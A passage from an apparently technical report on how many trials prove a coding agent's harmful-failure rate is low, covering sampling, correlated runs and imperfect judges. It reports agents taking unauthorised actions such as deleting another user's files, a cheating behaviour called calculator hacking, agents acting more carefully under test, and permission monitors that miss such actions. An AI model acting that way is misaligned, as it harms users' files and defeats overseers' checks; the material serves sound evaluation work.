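The failure rate in use is at most *r* times the rate under test conditions, so the developer has to show a test rate no higher than the target divided by *r*. For a target of 1 in 1,000, this takes 5,990 trials without a failure if *r* is 2, and 14,978 if *r* is 5. In the earlier example of system administrators, scripts that redefine the home directory rose from 0.1% of tasks to 0.5%, a ratio of 5.

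If the test omits a scenario, *r* is infinite and there is no limit. The developer can still make a claim if the omitted scenarios are rare enough, by assuming that the agent always fails in them. If they make up at most 0.05% of use, they account for at most half of the permitted failures, and 5,990 trials of the other scenarios without a failure would be enough evidence that those scenarios stay within the other half. But the developer needs evidence that the omitted scenarios are that rare, and a usage log can provide it only for scenarios that the log would have recorded.

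Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive a similar limit for nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. The tester runs a fixed number of trials, *nᵢ*, for each class of event, which has a share *pᵢ* of actual events. If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is approximately

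$$\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The class with the fewest trials relative to how often it occurs in use determines the bound on the failure rate, because in the worst case all the failures occur in that class. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with five classes and 3,000 trials without a failure, which support a bound of 1 in 1,000 if the test matches actual use. One class had only six trials, or 0.2% of the total. If that class makes up 10.2% of actual events, it is 51 times as common in use as in the test, and the bound rises to about 4%.

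Relatively few extra trials for rare classes can guard against uncertainty about how often each class occurs. In the same example, 300 more trials of the neglected class keep the worst-case bound to a little over 2 in 1,000, even if any one of the five classes gains ten percentage points. Adding 300 trials to every class, or 1,500 in all, would preserve the original bound. Smaller uncertainty requires fewer extra trials. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that giving 50 very rare classes at least five trials each adds no more than 250 trials to a test of 4,600.

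### Reweighting and stratified sampling

A developer who already has results from an unrepresentative test can often correct them. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains how, using the example of a program that tells dogs from cats in photographs. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and a customer in Germany has been promised 90% accuracy. Two testers each check this accuracy with 1,000 photographs.

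| Photographs | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| German ratio of dogs to cats | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester would accept the program and the second would reject it, although neither misjudged any photographs. Both would have got 90.7% if they had calculated the accuracy for each animal separately and weighted the results by the animals' true shares, 3/7 and 4/7.

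After reweighting, the 1,000 photographs give an answer only about as precise as 330 chosen at random from the true mix would, because the first tester's figure for dogs depends on just 100 photographs. Wiesbrock notes that testers also have to recalculate the significance of the results.

Testers can also plan for reweighting from the start. In stratified sampling, they divide the operational profile into groups, choose how many trials to run in each, and draw scenarios at random within every group. If group *g* has a share *w_g* of actual use, and *k_g* of its *n_g* trials fail, the estimated failure rate is

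$$\hat p=\sum_g w_g\,\frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

The table compares three ways to allocate 10,000 trials for the invented coding agent described earlier, which fails in about 25 of every 100,000 tasks. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

| Plan | Ordinary edits | Clean-ups | Home-directory scripts | Standard error per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the profile | about 9,800 | about 190 | about 10 | 16 |
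| Fixed numbers in proportion to use | 9,800 | 190 | 10 | 14 |
| More trials of risky tasks | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

Setting the number of trials for each type of task in proportion to its use barely improves on random draws. Concentrating 10,000 trials on risky tasks helps so much that random draws would need about 130,000 trials to match it. About 200 of the 10,000 trials would fail, a raw rate of 2%, but nearly all the failures would be on home-directory scripts, which the calculation weights by their 0.1% share of use.

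The gain is much smaller when the developer needs an upper bound. The standard error is small partly because ordinary edits almost never fail, and the developer cannot assume this before showing it. Suppose the third plan produces no failures among ordinary edits, 4 among clean-ups and 200 among scripts. The developer can get a cautious 95% bound by calculating a stricter bound for each group and adding them up, weighted by use. The total is about 90 failures per 100,000 tasks, and 57 of those come from the ordinary edits, even though none of them failed. With random draws, 10,000 trials would typically produce two or three failures, giving a bound of 63 or 78 per 100,000.

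The same thing happens when no trial fails. By Bishop and Povyakalo's formula, 10,000 failure-free trials support a bound of about 1 in 3,300 if they are allocated in proportion to use, but only about 1 in 2,400 under the third plan. Moving trials to the risky tasks is a good way to learn where the agent fails and how often, but it helps with an overall bound only if the developer has other grounds for believing that ordinary edits are safe.

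All of these methods depend on how the tester forms the groups. Reweighting corrects the proportions of the groups but not the mix of cases within each one, so if the "clean-ups" group contains only easy clean-ups, the estimate will still be misleading. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the groups until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, though he concedes that testers can hardly ever do this systematically. He recommends making the groups as fine as is practical, and reports that even a rough model of the environment worked better than choosing combinations of features without considering how often they occur.

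Software can form some of the groups. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests several such methods on language models that work with code. Two of them pick some inputs as centres, assign every other input to the nearest centre, and sample at random within the resulting groups. Inputs that the software groups together may not be equally dangerous to a user's files, so the developer would still want to check the groups against known failures.

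### Averages and user groups

Even when the average failure rate is correct, the rate for some users can be much higher. Suppose 2% of a coding agent's tasks come from people with an unusual backup system, and the agent deletes files in 2% of those tasks but never in others. The overall rate is 1 in 2,500, which is below the target of 1 in 1,000, but the rate for these users is 1 in 50, or 20 times the target.

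Wiesbrock describes a more troubling hypothetical case, in which an automatic train must miss no more than 1 in 100 million people on the track. The system misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are the same size, the average is about 1 in 100 million and the system meets the requirement, even though it misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often as light-skinned people. Wiesbrock concludes that the requirement must apply to each group separately.

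An overall test can miss a high failure rate in a small group of tasks. Of 2,995 trials drawn at random, about 60 would involve the unusual backup system. If none of those 60 failed, the developer could conclude only that the group's failure rate is below about 5%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for that group, the developer needs 2,995 trials from the group itself, all without failures. Collecting them through random draws from all tasks would take about 150,000 trials, so it makes more sense to sample the group directly.

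With ten groups, the minimum is 29,950 trials, all without a failure. The larger difficulty is that the agent must pass ten tests instead of one. An agent that fails in 1 of 10,000 tasks in every group has a 74% chance of passing any one zero-failure test, but only a 5% chance of passing all ten. Allowing up to three failures per group raises the chance of passing all ten to 92%, but requires 77,520 trials. At the invented price of $1 per trial, the developer would pay about $78,000, compared with $3,000 for a single overall test.

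The confidence level each test needs depends on what the developer plans to claim. If the developer makes a claim only when all ten groups pass, 95% confidence in each test is enough, because a group that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the developer instead makes a separate claim for each group that passes, the chance of making at least one false claim could be as high as 40%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require 99.5% confidence for each group, which takes 5,296 clean trials per group.

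Separate bounds also allow the claim to hold when the mix of users changes, because if every group's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, so is the average for any mix of the groups. The developer can also publish the number of trials and failures for each group, so that a company whose staff are mostly administrators can calculate a rate for its own mix. Reynolds argues that evaluators should preserve this kind of detail, since nobody can recover it from an average. But the number of possible groups is unlimited, so somebody has to decide before the test which ones should have their own bound.

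### The dispute over hard scenarios

Developers of self-driving cars have long debated whether to test mainly in ordinary or difficult conditions. Kalra and Paddock's estimate that testing would take hundreds of millions of miles made ordinary driving look impractical as a test. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) calls scenario-based testing the dominant response. Engineers stage a dangerous situation, such as another car cutting in sharply, on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for one to occur. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), researchers widely accept this as more efficient than field driving, and standards and regulations already include it.

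Hard scenarios are worth testing because nearly all driving is uneventful. A mile on an empty motorway shows almost nothing about how a car reacts when a child runs into the road, while a staged test shows this in seconds without endangering anyone.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that nobody knows when to stop such testing or how much risk remains afterwards. A team could test every category on its list and report 100% coverage without knowing how often each situation occurs on the road or how often the car would crash in it.

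Zhao and colleagues also question whether hard scenarios are always better at making cars safer. They consider a car with one fault that causes failures in a share *q* of real driving situations, and assume that engineers repair the fault completely once a test reveals it. After *t* tests in randomly chosen driving situations, the expected failure rate is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. If a staged scenario reveals the fault with probability *d*, the expected rate after *t* staged tests is *q*(1 − *d*)ᵗ. Staged tests therefore lower the expected failure rate more than random tests only if *d* is larger than *q*.

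That condition can fail when engineers spread their tests evenly over many categories. Suppose there are 100 categories and the fault affects only one of them. If that category makes up 0.1% of real driving, staged testing gives it ten times as many tests as random driving would. If it makes up 20%, as following another car in traffic might, staged testing gives it one-twentieth as many. This comparison assumes that a staged test within the category is no more likely to reveal the fault than an ordinary drive. Good engineers should be able to design staged tests that are more likely to reveal it, but only for faults they can imagine.

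Some evidence suggests that many faults appear in ordinary conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason not to test only extreme cases. But unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per mile, because ordinary conditions also account for most miles. If ordinary conditions made up 99% of driving and 90% of crashes, unusual conditions would be about 11 times as dangerous per mile.

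Liu and colleagues propose two tests. The first resembles a driving examination: the car faces staged situations of low, medium and high risk, and engineers leave out those that are trivial or physically impossible to survive. The second test estimates a crash rate. It starts with simulated traffic that imitates human drivers, then finds the nearby vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes it behave dangerously more often. Each simulated drive counts in proportion to

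$$W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

where *P(x)* is the probability of that sequence of events in natural traffic and *q(x)* its probability in the altered simulation. If the simulation makes a sharp cut-in 1,000 times as common as it is on real roads, a crash caused by one counts as a thousandth of a crash. This is the same reweighting as for dogs and cats, and it largely answers the statistical objection, since the tester can use hard scenarios and still estimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

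The estimate is only as accurate as *P(x)*. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that such methods typically need detailed data or validated simulations, and that real operating logs can be too coarse. Zhao and colleagues add that checking a simulator against a small sample of real driving proves little when failures are rare, because the sample will usually contain none.

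OpenAI has compared the two approaches directly on language models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response in each. They compared the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates after release. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the sample correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Predictions from prompts selected because they had caused misbehaviour before were correct 54% of the time. These figures cover only types of disallowed content, because the selected prompts did not test other misbehaviour.

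Predicting the size of a rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall as using the sample. The largest error was for a type of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The rate predicted from the sample was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, changes in what users asked would have made the predictions wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

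A coding agent's developer who allowed for an error of that size would need 7,488 clean trials instead of 2,995. But the factor of 2.5 comes from ChatGPT conversations without file attachments, and the sample excluded Codex and business customers. The developer would have to measure the equivalent factor for coding tasks, using real requests and realistic files. This would be difficult for outside evaluators because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally cannot access real users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, as a substitute and found that predictions based on it were weaker but still informative.

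## Repeated runs and other trials that are not independent

Because realistic scenarios can be hard to obtain but are easy to rerun, a developer with 100 good ones may run each 30 times and report 3,000 trials.

Take the earlier example of a coding agent that fails 10% of the time in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest. With 3,000 scenarios drawn at random and run once each, it has a 5% chance of a clean record. With 100 scenarios run 30 times each, the chance is much higher:

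$$(0.99 + 0.01\times 0.9^{30})^{100}\approx 0.38$$

The first term in the brackets is the chance that a scenario is harmless. The second is the chance that it is risky but the agent completes all 30 runs without failing. Nearly all of the 38% comes from samples that contain no risky scenario, so more runs of the same 100 scenarios would barely reduce it.

The gap widens if the agent always fails in 1 scenario in 1,000 and never in the others. The test with 3,000 scenarios still misses the problem 5% of the time, but the test with 100 scenarios misses it 90% of the time.

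### Effective sample size

Two runs of the same scenario share the same failure probability, *θ(s)*, so the result of one gives information about the other. The within-scenario correlation, *ρ*, measures how much. It is the variance between scenarios as a share of the total variance of a trial's outcome:

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\theta(S)]}{p(1-p)}$$

If the agent has the same failure probability everywhere, *ρ* is 0 and a repeated run is as good as a new scenario. If the agent always fails in some scenarios and never in the others, *ρ* is 1 and repeats add nothing. For *n* scenarios run *m* times each, the effective sample size is

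$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. In the first example *ρ* is about 0.1, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 770 independent trials. In the second example *ρ* is 1, so they are equivalent to 100. The effective sample size cannot exceed *n*/*ρ*, however large *m* becomes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this limit to models that rate the same item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

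The formula is risky when failures are very rare, because it requires a value for *ρ* that the developer can't estimate well. A test with no failures has no variation from which to estimate *ρ*, and a test with one or two has hardly any. Estimating *ρ* from how often the agent completes its tasks would not solve this, since what makes a task hard to complete may have little to do with what makes the agent delete files. A developer who assumed a *ρ* of 0.1 when the true value was 1 would count 100 independent trials as 770.

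Without good evidence about *ρ*, the safe course is to count scenarios instead of runs. The developer marks a scenario as failed if any of its runs failed, then applies the exact binomial bound to the number of scenarios. The result is a valid upper bound on *p*, because the chance of at least one failure in *m* runs is never smaller than the chance of a failure in one run. 100 scenarios without a failure give a bound of only 1 in 34, whether the developer ran each once or 30 times.

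All 3,000 runs count in full if the claim covers only the 100 scenarios on the list and the runs of each are independent. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* likewise distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population of similar questions. A claim about a coding agent's failures in actual use concerns the wider population.

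### Correlation in tests of agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several configurations of coding agents ten times on each of 500 software-repair tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. A single configuration's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable.

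However, the runs were far from independent. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only 0.5% of them in all five attempts and 88% at least once. It actually solved 15.5% in all five and 52.9% at least once, because it solved some tasks reliably and others almost never.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between runs of the same question directly, mostly with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across models and difficulty levels. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. At those values, the 3,200 runs of the FRAMES questions give about as much information as 70 to 100 independent runs. Mustahsan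 and colleagues warn against pooling repeated runs, but the first standard-error formula in their paper divides by the total number of runs. For the FRAMES runs, that formula would make the standard error about six times too small.

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, calculated effective sample sizes for seven collections of agent runs, including these five:

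| Kind of task | Tasks | Runs | Within-task correlation | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use dialogues | 84 | 1,280 | 0.25 | 257 |
| Terminal sessions | 13 | 520 | 0.43 | 30 |
| Live websites | 68 | 200 | 0.49 | 91 |
| Simple web tasks, small agents | 32 | 512 | 0.80 | 39 |
| Code repair | 382 | 899 | 0.64 | 459 |

The effective sample size for the code-repair runs is about half the number of runs despite a high correlation, because there are only two or three runs per task. For the terminal sessions, which have 40 runs per task, it is only 6% of the number of runs. All of these correlations are for task completion. The correlation for a rare failure, such as an unauthorised deletion, could be quite different.

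### Intervals that account for groups

When failures are common enough to measure, the simplest remedy is to average the runs of each task and treat each average as a single observation. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) compare this with treating every run as independent, using simulated results from 20 tasks run 20 times each. The standard error is 0.073 when calculated from the task averages, but 0.025 when calculated from all 400 runs. With more runs per task, the second figure shrinks steadily, while the first stays large because there are still only 20 tasks.

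*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which extend this idea to groups of unequal size. They adjust automatically to the correlation in the data, but they tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups.

Another method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. It has to sample whole tasks first. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a test of engineering design by agents, draws 26 tasks with replacement and then draws from the three runs within each. *evalci* (2026) provides software that similarly resamples whole groups.

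Gan and colleagues tested what happens when an evaluator ignores the groups. They wanted to let an automatic judge decide as many runs as possible while keeping its error rate below a fixed limit. With a 20% limit, an exact binomial bound that treated runs as independent let the judge decide 98% of runs on the simple web tasks. When they resampled whole tasks, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of samples, although the bound should keep this to 5%. With a 10% limit, using one run per task or dividing the number of runs by the design effect was too cautious to allow any automatic decisions. A bootstrap over tasks allowed a useful share, and in simulations the error rate exceeded the limit at most 1% of the time, even with 20 tasks. The evidence against the binomial bound is less conclusive than the 17.5% suggests, because the bound held in three simulations designed to make it fail.

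If no run failed, the bootstrap doesn't give a useful upper limit on the failure rate, because every new sample also contains no failures and the limit is always zero. Milletarì and Kundu point out that standard errors calculated from the observed rate have the same problem. Counting failed scenarios and applying the exact bound avoids it.

Hierarchical models estimate both the average failure probability and how much it varies between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu use three levels, with runs grouped within tasks and tasks within business settings such as retail or banking. NIST fitted related statistical models to results from 22 language models, estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system. These often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that a Bayesian model with groups outperformed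 the usual approximations on small samples. When there are hardly any failures, though, the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the variation. A model that assumes failure probabilities vary smoothly may effectively rule out the possibility that the agent always fails in one scenario out of 1,000.

### Dividing a budget between scenarios and runs

The variance of the estimated failure rate has two parts:

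$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

Here *σ_b²* is the variance between scenarios and *σ_w²* is the average variance between runs of one scenario. If the total number of runs, *nm*, is fixed, the second part is fixed too, and only more scenarios can reduce the first. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and five times as much variance between questions as within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each. Running 400 questions once each would nearly halve that lower standard error.

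This assumes that a new scenario costs no more than another run. If a new scenario costs *c_s* to prepare and each run costs *c_r*, the number of runs per scenario that gives the most precise estimate for the money is

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_r}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If an engineer has to build each scenario by hand, at 20 times the cost of a run, the best number of runs per scenario is 13 or 14 when *ρ* is 0.1 and four or five when *ρ* is 0.5. If the developer can take scenarios from a usage log at almost no cost, one run per scenario is best. These figures apply to estimating a rate. For the bound that counts scenarios, one run per scenario is always enough, and more runs only give the agent more chances to fail.

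*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Allocating the budget first to more questions and then to different prompt wordings roughly halved the error.

Some repeats still help show whether failures depend on the scenario or on chance. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, estimate the average over 4,400 planned runs, five on each of 880 coding tasks, by carrying out only 1,100. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the paired results nearly always agree, the remaining planned runs probably would too, so the interval for the average can be narrower. It was narrower than with purely random selection for 15 of 16 model configurations,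 with a median reduction of 30.6%.

That works less well for rare failures. If the coding agent fails 10% of the time in 1% of scenarios, there is a 67% chance that 220 pairs will show no disagreement. Plans that adapt to early results can also miss rare failures. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a pilot stage in which every task gets a few runs, followed by more runs of the tasks whose results vary most. Five pilot runs of a scenario with a 10% failure rate would all succeed 59% of the time, and the remaining runs might then go to other scenarios.

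Repeats are most valuable for diagnosis. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on each of 32 combinations of a scenario and a simulated user. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. With only one run of each, the developer would not have known which passes were luck. It would make sense to run the file-deleting agent hundreds of times on suspicious scenarios, such as scripts that redefine the home directory, and to keep those runs separate from the trials that support the overall claim.

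### Links between different scenarios

Trials can be related even if no scenario appears twice. A developer might generate 3,000 tasks from 40 templates, or take 50 tasks from each of 60 code repositories. All the tasks in one repository share its folder structure and clean-up scripts, so one dangerous script could affect many of them. If the correlation within a repository is only 0.05, the 3,000 tasks provide about as much information as 870 independent ones. If the developer has no evidence about the correlation, the safe method is to count each repository as one trial. With 60 trials and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is no tighter than about 5%.

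Whether shared repositories matter depends on how the developer chose the tasks. If the developer drew each task separately and at random from the operational profile, two tasks may come from the same repository without invalidating the calculation. The problem arises when the developer chooses repositories first and then takes many tasks from each. *GYROval* cites statistical work by Abadie and colleagues for the point that the need to adjust for groups comes from how the sample was drawn, and that correlation within groups is not enough by itself to require an adjustment. A usage log can create the same problem if the developer samples a few hundred users and takes all their tasks.

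Conversation history and leftover files can link one trial to the next. If an agent redefines HOME in one task, the next task in the same terminal session may fail as a result. Starting each trial with a new session and a restored file system removes this link, but the test then leaves out failures that build up over a long session. If users often give the agent several tasks in a row, the developer could treat the whole session as one trial.

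The service that runs the model is harder to reset. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* acknowledges that shared model state, temporary server conditions and rate limits can make repeated responses correlated, and that intervals that assume independence may then be too narrow. For example, if an overloaded server cuts tasks short one afternoon, thousands of trials might end before the agent reaches the command that would have deleted something. Spreading trials over several days and servers reduces the chance that one such episode affects the whole test. Recording the time, server, repository and template of every trial lets an assessor check for clusters of failures later.

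### The cost of a small doubt about independence

An assessor can rarely be certain that no link remains. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate how much that uncertainty matters. They use a model in which each test has the same overall failure probability, *p*, but a failure is followed by another with probability *λ*. If *λ* equals *p*, the tests are independent. If *λ* is larger, failures cluster together, and so do successes. The chance of *n* tests without a failure is

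$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

When *λ* is 1, the system passes all the tests or fails all of them, so the probability of passing them all is 1 − *p*, however many there are. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 times could then pass a test of any length with a probability of almost 0.9999.

Salako and Zhao let the assessor assign a small probability to the possibility that tests are correlated. They then use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable prior belief that fits what the assessor can justify. With a 5% probability of positive correlation, confidence in the system rises at first as tests pass, then falls towards zero. Confidence falls because even a very reliable system becomes less likely to pass every test as the number of independent tests grows, whereas if tests are perfectly correlated, a record without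 failures is equally likely at any length. Negative correlation, in which failures tend to be followed by successes, makes almost no difference when no test fails.

A follow-up paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that even a small doubt about independence can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who is certain the tests are independent gets a 99% bound of 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor gives positive correlation a probability of just 0.35%, the bound is 1 in 10, about 2,000 times higher. Both figures assume some prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000.

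The same calculation applies to the coding agent. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident before testing that the agent's failure rate is no more than 1 in 10,000. The table gives the lowest justified confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Clean trials | No doubt about independence | 1% probability of positive correlation | 5% probability of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 97% | 96% | 89% |
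| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 84% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 78% | 41% |

A 1% doubt makes little difference at 3,000 trials, the number the target requires. But it prevents a developer from reaching very high confidence just by running more trials, because confidence peaks at about 97% after some 5,600.

These are worst cases, because the calculation assigns all of the doubt to perfect correlation in a system that only just misses the target, which would be a strange coincidence. The model also links only consecutive tests, and the strength of the link never changes. But Salako and Zhao argue that an assessor who has no evidence against the worst case should not dismiss it. They also treat it as a stand-in for more ordinary problems, such as every test being too easy or a judge missing failures.

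Confidence does not collapse in this way if the system might be free of faults, because a fault-free system would account for an endless run of successes as well as perfect correlation would. Salako and Zhao consider freedom from faults plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for the machine-learning software in a self-driving car, and a coding agent is much more like the car's software. A few isolated failures can also help if the assessor's prior confidence is strong enough. One failure among thousands of successes rules out perfect correlation, so further successes can again raise confidence towards certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of trials needed.

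## Failures that testing does not see

A record with no failures can be misleading even when the trials are independent and the scenarios are well chosen. The judge (the person, program or model that decides whether a trial was a failure) may miss a deletion. The agent may also behave more carefully in tests than with users.

### Missed failures

Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it detects. An agent with failure rate *p* then has a probability *sp* of producing a detected failure in any trial. A test with no detections therefore limits *sp*, not *p*, and the zero-failure formula becomes

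$$(1-sp_0)^n\le\alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-sp_0)}$$

For a target failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the number of clean trials needed is 2,995 with a judge that catches every failure, 3,744 with one that catches 80%, and 5,990 with one that catches half.

Veterinary authorities use the same calculation to show that a country is free of a disease, because blood tests miss some infected animals. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* assumes a sensitivity of 80% and aims to detect the disease if it is present in 3.5% of herds. For 95% confidence, the formula gives a sample of 106 herds, as in the report. The assumed sensitivity is uncertain, however. It was 83% in experiments, 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria, and 75–80% in later field trials elsewhere. At 59%, the authorities would need to test 144 herds.

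Recent measurements of model judges vary even more. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves or blocks the agent's riskier commands in place of the user, a task much like judging whether a deletion was authorised. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission.

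People can be far worse than an automated check at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research company showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A developer who relies on human judges should keep the judges' sessions short and also measure what share of failures they catch.

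Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission checkers of three coding agents on tasks such as cleaning up old files and branches. The checkers approved 54–93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the checker let the agent delete another user's. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools. When the request stated the rules, the checkers approved 8–26% of the unauthorised actions.

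The developer should therefore write down what the agent may delete in each scenario and give these rules to the judge. The agent should see them only if real users would supply them. When Yang and colleagues included the rules in the requests and reran the tasks 384 times, the agents attempted no unauthorised actions. A test with such careful requests would underestimate the failure rate of an agent whose users write "clean up my old files".

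A test can also fail to record a failure that its model judge detected. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers found 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge's notes mentioned a suspected bug in 125, but the check passed every one because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

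The table's last column gives the number of clean trials the coding agent would need if its judge missed failures at the same rate.

| Judge and failures | Missed | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | about 3,200 |
| Claude Code auto mode, 1,053 planted commands | 11% | about 3,400 |
| Claude Code auto mode, 52 real unauthorised actions | 17% | about 3,600 |
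| Claude Code checker, 24 unauthorised actions | 54% | about 6,500 |
| Qwen Code checker, 35 unauthorised actions | 80% | about 15,000 |
| Codex checker, 84 unauthorised actions | 93% | about 42,000 |
| Ordering agent's quality check, 23 defects | 100% | no number is enough |

### False alarms

Wrongly flagged successes become a bigger problem as the agent improves. Suppose the judge flags 1 successful trial in 1,000 by mistake. If the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Even an agent that never failed would have only a 5% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a flag. A person therefore has to review each flag before it counts as a failure.

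A reviewer can easily check the three or so flags in such a test, but a judge that examines every command separately can raise many more. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. At that rate, if each task had 50 calls and the errors were independent, 18% of clean tasks would contain a false alarm, and a test of 2,995 trials would need more than 500 reviews. Reviewers can also wrongly dismiss real failures. If they dismiss one in ten of those the judge flags, a judge with 80% sensitivity effectively has 72%, and the test needs 4,160 clean trials.

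A developer can often tolerate more false alarms in a test than in a product. Auto mode has a fast first stage that misses 6.6% of the real unauthorised actions but wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second stage removes most of these false alarms but raises the miss rate to 17%. In a test, people could review the first stage's flags instead.

The alternative to reviewing flags is to correct for false alarms statistically. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe this for Pinterest, which estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of successes, the corrected failure rate is

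$$\hat p=\frac{\text{share of trials flagged}-f}{s-f}$$

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this correction into a pass-or-fail test. The share of flagged trials must be below *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p₀*, where *p₀* is the target failure rate, by a margin that allows for uncertainty in *s* and *f*. With *s* at 80% and both *f* and *p₀* at 1 in 1,000, the limit before the margin is 1.8 flags per 1,000 trials, only 0.8 more than an agent that never fails would produce. Suppose the developer estimates *f* from 10,000 successful trials checked by people, estimates *s* from 100 known failures, and then has the judge score another 10,000 trials. Even a perfect agent would pass this test less than half the time. The 10,000 trials that people had already checked would be enough to support the claim if they were a random sample of use. The correction is more useful for common failures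 than for rare ones, for which it is usually better to review the flags.

### Estimating the judge's sensitivity

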